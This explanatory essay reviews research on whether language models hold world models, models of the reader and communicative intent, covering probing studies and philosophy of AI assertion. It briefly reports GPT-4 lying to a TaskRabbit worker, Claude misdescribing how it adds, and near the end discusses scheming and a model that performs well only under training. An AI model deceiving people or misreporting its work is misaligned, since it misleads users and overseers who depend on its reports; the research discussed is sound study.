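Rotating the world barely changed GPT-3's score, although that score was only 30%. GPT-3 seems to have learned something about how directions relate to each other and could apply it once a prompt gave it a starting point. Michael's octopus similarly learns the colour scales underwater and needs only a little help on land. Patel and Pavlick suggest that developers might ground large text-only models in this way with relatively little data. But their grids were made of text, and they accept that a text-only model's concepts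 have no connection to the outside world.

### The octopus and the yellow banana

People rarely write that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it. They are more likely to mention the colour if the banana is green. This tendency to leave out the obvious is called *reporting bias*, and it might give a system that learns only from text a distorted picture of the world.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested this directly. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", an example of reporting bias. The researchers asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared their answers with the predictions of several text-only models. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, counting phrases in books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time,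 compared with 42.9% for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and 40.4% for GPT-2. Models that had also learned from images were less affected by reporting bias, as Bender and Koller would have expected.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). After five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got 82.3% of the single-colour objects right, and Google's PaLM got 80.8%. The smallest GPT-3 model got 19.7%. As GPT-3 grew, its answers agreed more and more with people's judgments, while its agreement with the phrase counts levelled off, so the larger models did not improve simply by imitating the books more faithfully.

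So the distortion that Paik and colleagues found was a limit of their models, not of text itself. How the larger models overcame it is less clear. They may have combined many indirect clues about bananas or picked up a few longer passages that state the colour outright. Liu and colleagues could not tell which, because they counted only short phrases, in books that were not necessarily part of the models' training data. Either way, the result undermines one argument that text can't teach a model such facts, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had an internal model of a banana.

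### Reading a map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave the models nearly 40,000 place names and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures' deaths, artworks and news headlines.

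They tested the probes on names that weren't in the probes' training data. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average location for every place. Probes on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. They scored 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for artworks and 0.75 for headlines. Scores were higher for larger models, and nonlinear probes barely improved on linear ones.

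Gurnee and Tegmark themselves explain that this result might mean less than it appears to. Perhaps the network records only which country a place is in, and the probe, which was trained on real coordinates, supplies each country's location. The map would then be in the probe, which could put Lyon in the right area using only the network's record that it is in France.

To check, they trained probes on every country except one and tested them on the missing country, measuring error on a scale where 0.5 is chance and lower is better. For the largest model, holding out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far from chance. In New York City, holding out whole boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. For the held-out countries, the probe tended to get the direction right but the exact position wrong.

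Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has a map in its own coordinates, and that the probe had to learn to translate them into latitude and longitude. The network would then be like the learner who knows how the three towns are arranged but not where they are on the ground. They also found individual neurons that tracked location or date, and ran some basic interventions to check that the model used them. They don't claim that such a map is a full model of the world, since it doesn't show what causes what.

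Getting something like a map from text doesn't require a sophisticated network. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti and colleagues, 2022) discusses evidence that counts of which words occur together are enough to recover some properties of geographical maps. People mention Lyon more often with Grenoble than with Osaka, for example. This makes it less surprising when a probe finds a map inside a network, but the map is no less real if the network uses it.

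### Programs that came with examples

Bender and Koller predicted that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does, though they conceded that tests with sample inputs and outputs would give it partial grounding. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tried something close to this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), using a much simpler language in which short programs move a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer to predict the text of these programs, then probed it for the state of the grid as it wrote a program.

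The probe could increasingly recover a program's intermediate states, although the training text had never included them. The network had apparently learned something about what each command does. To check that the probe hadn't learned this instead of the network, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings and trained new probes to read the states that would result. Those probes did worse, which suggests that the network's activations reflected the original meanings.

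However, every program in the training data came after several examples of inputs and outputs, shown as grids before and after the robot moved. Bender and Koller had exempted this kind of information from their claim about pure code, so the experiment doesn't refute that claim. It does count against their further suggestion that developers would have to equip a system to recognise and interpret such examples, since this network had only learned to predict the next token.

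### Taxi routes and orbits

A probe can succeed even if the network's world model is incoherent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. By the usual standards, the transformers had learned the streets, because they nearly always proposed legal turns and a probe could usually identify the junction the taxi had reached.

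Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same junction by different routes and are heading for the same place, the same directions should be possible from there on, but the networks often treated the two cases differently. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The networks also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours.

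In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. This should have been easy if it had discovered Newton's law of gravity, but the forces it predicted didn't follow the law. This is a problem for Guerzhoy's suggestion that an octopus might settle on the simplest theory that explains its messages, as astronomers eventually did, because a system can evidently predict very well without finding that theory.

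Neither result shows that a network has no model of its world. The taxi networks had something that worked on ordinary journeys, and a person can drive to work for years with a mistaken idea of how two districts connect. But a good score on familiar text doesn't show that the model behind it is accurate, and an error may show up only when circumstances change.

### Invented languages

The most recent test examines only the models' output, not the network's internals. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models and asked for text that followed them. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts included no sample output. A model that relied only on which words usually go together would tend to get the answers wrong, because the correct text was unlike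 ordinary text.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a basic version of Llama and a version of Qwen in two settings, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The results varied widely, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what the models wrote.

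The study by Zimmerman and colleagues is an early report of unfinished work, but it makes explaining everything language models do by surface patterns difficult. They call that explanation the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. They present it as something people often take the phrase to imply, and don't claim to have tested the 2021 paper itself. A model that follows the rules of an invented language must represent those rules in some way, but that is different from representing the state of a world. The study therefore adds less to the case for world models than its title might suggest.

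### Is a board inside a network grounding?

Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is grounded in "any" model of the world. Othello-GPT learned only to predict strings, so it is a language model by their definition, and its moves depend on a model of the board. Their denial is therefore false as a general claim about language models. For models of ordinary English, the best evidence comes from T5 and BART, which, after some extra training, used a rough record of what was in a few beakers. There is less evidence that larger models use their maps. The tests of GPT-3 examined only its answers.

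A more modest claim would fit the evidence better: a language model's text often doesn't rest on one coherent and accurate model of the world. GPT-3's biography of Dmitry Utkin had him sitting in parliament and leading troops at the same time, an error one would expect from a system that keeps track of a situation only roughly. How roughly has to be assessed for each system, and the answer may be different for later ones.

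Whether Othello-GPT's internal board counts as grounding is a separate question, because grounding would have to connect the network's 60 words to squares on an actual board. On a real Othello board with the first four discs in place and black to move, the rules look the same after a half turn or a reflection across either diagonal, so there are four equally good ways to assign the names A1 to H8 to the squares. The rules that Othello-GPT learned don't determine which of the four people use, so it has the structure of the board but no connection between its words and the actual squares.

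Bender and Koller could therefore accept the Othello-GPT results and still maintain that the network hasn't learned what "C5" refers to. But it lacks very little anchoring. Once somebody points out one square off the diagonals, such as C5, only one of the four arrangements is left, and the network's record then applies to every other square on the real board.

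## Is there evidence of a model of the reader, or of intentions?

Othello-GPT's moves depend on an internal record of the board. But a world model is no evidence against the 2021 paper's other two claims, that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind and no communicative intent. A board has no beliefs to represent, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network was trying to communicate.

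To have a model of the reader's mind, a network would need some record of what this reader knows, believes or wants, and its text would have to depend on that record. It would also have to keep that record separate from its record of the facts. If a user thinks her train leaves at six but the timetable gives five, the network would have to represent both times and mark six as her belief.

Communicative intent requires more than a model of the reader. On Grice's account, the system must also aim to produce some effect in the reader and rely on the reader recognising that aim. A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others, so each experiment may provide evidence for only some of them.

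### A chatbot's guess about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 for a record of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find enough real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations with users who had been assigned them.

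Researchers ended each conversation with a message such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained linear probes on the network's activations at that point. On conversations held out from training, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

The added message might have prompted the network to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. But Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the addition, and these were still right between 91% and 96% of the time.

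They used the second set to push the activations towards one type of user and then towards a contrasting type. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event, and had the model answer each one both ways. GPT-4 then had to say which answer was meant for which type of user. It was right for all the questions on age and education, 97% of those on socioeconomic status and 93% of those on gender. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

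Some of the effects were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried a version of the chatbot that displayed its estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One man, who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the display showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. His case is better evidence of a model of the reader than a correct guess would have been, because the chatbot's mistaken internal estimate explained its answers.

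A sceptic can say that the network has only learned which answers usually go with which messages. People who write like teenagers tend to get replies suited to teenagers, and a network could learn this pattern without representing anyone. The intervention rules out the simplest version of this objection, since the answer changed while the user's message stayed the same. But the researchers may have been pushing the network towards the sort of answer older people get, rather than changing a representation of the user's age. It would be hard to tell which from the answers.

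The 2021 paper also denied something more specific than what Chen and colleagues found. It denied that language models have a model of the reader's state of mind, and age and income aren't states of mind. A shop assistant can guess a customer's budget from his shoes without knowing what he is thinking.

### Who knows about the milk?

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested for beliefs directly. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this in one version of the story but not in the other. Psychologists use such stories with children because saying correctly what Noor believes in the second version requires keeping her belief apart from the facts.

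The researchers gave a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained linear probes on the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

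For the intervention, they pushed these heads in the direction that the probes associated with the character's false belief. They then asked the models what the character believed, giving two options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral and for a chat model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

| Model | Intervention | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
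|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without the intervention, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew the facts. The intervention nearly doubled the share of stories for which it got both versions right, the one where the character saw the change and the one where she missed it. A push towards the same answer in every story couldn't have done this unless Mistral already distinguished the two versions, so it apparently had information about the character's belief that it mostly didn't use. The evidence from DeepSeek is less convincing. It did much better when the character missed the change but worse when she saw it, and the share with both right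 hardly changed, so the intervention may simply have made it more likely to answer as if she didn't know.

The same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on different questions, where it had to predict what a mistaken character would do.

Zhu and colleagues mention critics who compare such abilities to those of stochastic parrots, or of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. These critics think the models may only be reproducing patterns from their training text. Stories in which somebody "does not see" a change probably tend to continue with that person being mistaken, and a network could learn this without any notion of belief. The researchers found that the words that most affected the belief directions were those about what the character wanted and did, what changed, and whether she saw it. These words are relevant to working out a belief, but a shortcut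 would use some of them too. A harder test would use stories that never mention seeing and only place Noor in the cellar when the change happens.

Noor is also a character and not the reader, so Zhu and colleagues found signs of a model of someone else's mind. Chen and colleagues did find a model of the reader, but it didn't include the reader's mind. Together, the two studies make it hard to maintain that such systems have nothing from which to build a model of the reader's mind. Neither study shows a chatbot keeping track of its user's mistaken belief about a train and choosing its words accordingly.

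*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that good scores on tests like Noor's must come from some mechanism other than an understanding of other minds. On this argument, understanding other minds means understanding what causes people to believe and do things, and language models cannot learn causal relations, so they cannot form intentions about other people's mental states. The step from minds to intentions agrees with Grice's account, in which a speaker needs some grasp of what the hearer believes. The claim that models cannot learn causal relations is harder to accept. Watching events happen together often isn't enough to learn what causes what, but text also contains many reports of what people did and what happened as a result, and a learner might learn a good deal about causes from those.

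### A rhyme chosen in advance

There is less direct evidence for or against the denial of communicative intent, partly because researchers have to decide what an intention would look like inside a network. They can start by testing whether a language model ever selects part of its output before writing the words that lead up to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One first line ended in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that candidates for the rhyme were already active at the line break, and that Claude then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". The researchers found that the internal pattern for "rabbit" also affected the middle of the line, where it favoured a comparison using "like a", which could lead to "rabbit". When they suppressed the pattern, the line ended in "habit"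 instead.

The researchers could also choose the word that ended the line. After a first line about the gentle light of a silver moon, Claude normally wrote a second line ending in "night". When the researchers activated the pattern for "green" before the second line began, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line on the word they had chosen in 70% of cases.

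So the network can represent an ending in advance and fit the earlier words to it. This is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly stitching together", at least for rhymes. It also fits the definition of a goal in a small way, because the behaviour is organised around an outcome, and the earlier words change when the planned ending does.

But the planned outcome here is a word at the end of a line, whereas Grice's first condition requires an intended effect in a hearer. The experiment gives no evidence that Claude chose "rabbit" to amuse anyone. Planning would also help a pure predictor, since poets choose rhymes in advance, and a network that anticipates the rhyme will better predict the words before it. To get evidence for Grice's first condition, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a different kind of target. For example, they would have to find a pattern that represents the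 reader being reassured, and show that suppressing it changes the wording throughout a reply.

### Words put in a model's mouth

People can usually distinguish what they meant to say from a slip of the tongue. But a chatbot asked whether it meant something could produce a convincing answer whatever had happened inside it, because its training text is full of people explaining themselves.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, tested whether changing a model's internal state also changed its reports about that state. Lindsey inserted the pattern of activations for a known concept and asked the model about its own state. In some situations, the model reported that something was there and named the concept correctly.

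In the experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* most relevant to intentions, researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, as though the model had written it. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. The researchers then repeated the conversation but planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations from just before the word. This time the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

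The model's answer could depend on its state during an earlier turn. A transformer draws on its activations for earlier tokens whenever it processes a new one, so a trace of that state is still available.

The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on whether its earlier state fitted the word. A system that couldn't tell its own words from planted ones would be a poor candidate for meaning anything, and these models sometimes could. But the model had not chosen "bread" in the second case either. Its report depends on a match between a state and a word, and researchers can produce that match artificially. As with the rhyme, the intention it reports is to produce a certain word. The researchers did not ask what effect the word was supposed to have on a reader, so the experiment leaves all three of Grice's conditions open.

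The ability is also unreliable. When other researchers repeated the tests on open models, the models often reported that something unusual had happened but could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. In another test, one model detected planted concepts only 0.3% of the time. This rose to 39.2% when the prompt explained how such introspection might work, with few extra false alarms.

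Outside these experiments, a model's account of itself can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had evidently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. A chatbot's explanation of why it told you something deserves caution for the same reason.

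### What a model is ready to report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes a method for finding the representations that a model is ready to put into words at any point, whether or not it goes on to do so. The researchers call these representations the J-space.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory. Much of what the brain does never reaches awareness, but some information becomes available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The researchers found that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude. Once the pattern for France is active there, for example, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space can also hold intermediate reasoning steps that the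 model does not write down.

The researchers then blocked the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude "still interacted normally", wrote fluent, grammatical text and got simple facts right, but could no longer do the more demanding kinds of reasoning.

An intention of the kind Grice described would need something like a workspace, because a speaker who relies on a hearer to recognise her aim has to combine that aim with what she knows about the hearer. A network could do that in a workspace, so the result makes it easier to imagine a language model meeting the second and third conditions. It doesn't show that Claude ever meets them, because representing France is not the same as wanting a reader to believe something about France.

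The blocking experiment also gives sceptics some support. If Claude can chat normally without the J-space, ordinary chat is poor evidence of deliberate intentions, much as the octopus could exchange evening notes without knowing what a coconut was. That support is limited, since Grice never required a speaker to plan every remark, and people also often talk without thinking.

The comparison with the brain has also drawn attention to whether Claude is conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the original theory, responded to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in reply to their queries. The explainer *J-Space* concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences. Grice's conditions don't mention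 experience, so one could settle that question and still not know whether Claude means anything by what it writes.

### Assistants trained on more than text

The chatbots in these studies had all been trained further to converse or follow instructions, so the results can't refute a claim about models trained only to predict text. The best evidence that those models represent other people's minds is still the kind Andreas collected, from networks that track an author's attitude or beliefs.

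It also means that the 2020 argument about text-only training does not directly apply to the assistants most people now use. Developers have since added several things to that training, and these additions affect the two papers' arguments differently.

Chatbots are now trained on people's ratings of their answers, or on the ratings of a second network trained to imitate those people. This weakens the main reason given in 2021 for denying that language models have communicative intent, because training now depends, at least indirectly, on how the text affects a reader.

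Captioned photographs provide some of the connection between words and the world that text alone lacks, as Bender and Koller acknowledged. But they have little to do with whether the system intends to communicate anything.

An assistant that writes and runs a program gets the result back. If the program crashes, the error message depends on what the computer did, not on what people usually write. When developers reward finished tasks, training favours text that brings about a particular outcome, and that outcome may have nothing to do with a reader.

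These assistants do not necessarily have intentions. An argument that starts from text-only training implies nothing either way about a system trained on more than text. A camera that labels dogs connects a word with things in the world without intending to communicate. Ratings may favour reassuring answers much as evolution favoured flowers that attract bees, though flowers don't intend to attract them. Human feedback makes it more plausible that a network would learn to aim at effects on readers, because training would now reward that aim, but whether it has learned this depends on what happens inside the network.

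### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Philosophers have addressed this question using *speech acts*, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising or baptising a child. One argument that language models perform no speech acts relies on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. According to this argument, a speaker must be able to perform speech acts, which require intentions, and language models have no intentions. If a tortoise happened to trace the perfect advice for you in the sand, it wouldn't have told you anything, and on this view a chatbot's advice differs only in being good more often.

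The argument includes a test in which you are given useless advice about hunting deer. If a person gave the advice, you can ask whether he was mistaken or was trying to protect the deer. If a chatbot gave it, the second possibility supposedly makes no sense, because a mechanism can only work or malfunction.

It does make some sense to ask whether GPT-4 had an intention when it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. The claim was hardly a malfunction like a wrong sum, even if one doubts that GPT-4 had a real aim. The Kantian reply is that the goal has to be the system's own, and that only something that maintains itself, as even a single cell does, has such goals. Experiments on networks would then be irrelevant, since they can show what a system is organised to bring about but not whether the goal is its own. It is also unclear why keeping oneself alive should matter for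 telling somebody something, since a hunger striker can still make an assertion.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, replace the question about intentions with two requirements. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. People can sanction a liar, for example, by no longer trusting him, and he has reason to care about losing their trust. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is to continue a text. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second requirement.

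This develops the accountability test in the 2021 footnote into a more careful theory. Treating sanctions as a condition on asserting is more plausible than treating accountability as a sign of intent, because assertion is a social practice with rules. But failing this test would not show that a chatbot lacks communicative intent.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider whether people or companies can use an AI system to make assertions on their behalf. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if chatbots are treated as proxies, nobody is responsible for some of their utterances. Responsibility would then seem to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

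Other philosophers look for a position in between. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty objections to the idea that chatbots assert things but don't think it can be dismissed, and suggest calling chatbots "proto-assertors". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' output is literally meaningless and that users engage in make-believe in which it means something. Users can still learn from it, as they do from a scientific instrument. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, connects assertion with respect. Cooperative speakers show each other respect by caring about getting things right for each other, and people owe respect to those who show it to them. If we owe chatbots no such respect, they aren't cooperative speakers. This conclusion about what chatbots are depends on a moral judgment about how to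 treat them, so it won't persuade anyone who is unsure of that judgment.

These positions often differ more about what asserting is than about what chatbots do. Leighton (2026) similarly complains in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the dispute conflates separate dimensions of meaning and agency.

### Names that nobody has used before

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) comes closer to a test. It begins with the view that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and have no beliefs or desires. On this view, a model's text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training data. This can be true even of sentences nobody has written before, since an n-gram model can also combine meaningful words in new ways.

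New names are a problem for this view. Suppose a chatbot sorting a thousand customer complaints puts 43 of them into a group, calls it "the Tuesday orphans", and uses that name throughout its report. The name seems to refer to those 43 complaints. But nobody had used it before, so it has no history leading back to them, as "Peano" has a history leading back to Peano. If the name refers to them before anybody reads the report, its reference can't come from the reader either.

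One can still explain the name by the meanings of older words and the pattern of its use, but the paper argues that such explanations become complicated and predict less than the idea that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. *Interpretationists* think that to have such attitudes is to behave in ways that the attitudes best explain, so for them this is evidence that the model has them.

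The argument explicitly depends on interpretationism, so somebody who thinks that intentions require a particular inner mechanism need not accept it. Even an interpretationist might question how much it proves. To explain why the chatbot keeps using "the Tuesday orphans" for the same complaints, we need a stable link between the label and the group, but we don't obviously need to assume that the chatbot wants the reader to recognise something. The evidence for communicative intent is therefore weaker than the evidence for reference.

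### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, researchers tried to find out whether apes could master human language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute compare that work with recent studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They find that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers studying scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

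The TaskRabbit story is a good example of what worries them, because it is a single episode and readers infer most of the intent to deceive from a few lines of text. The experiments on rhymes and on "bread" are less open to the complaint about anecdotes, because the researchers changed something inside the model and checked the result, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. The complaint about theory applies more to these experiments. "Planning" and "introspection" are words for what people do, and it takes some care not to read more of the human version into the results than the experiments tested.

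People who worry about scheming can reasonably answer part of the criticism. They can use Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, which leaves out intentions. Missing a dangerous system could also do far more harm than overestimating an ape's abilities.

Whether a chatbot has an aim of its own matters when developers try to fix its behavior. A chatbot might falsely tell users that it has double-checked a sum. If it says this because raters liked hearing it, developers can change what the raters reward. If it says this to protect some aim of its own, it may learn to give the right answers only during training, and better ratings would then hide the problem.
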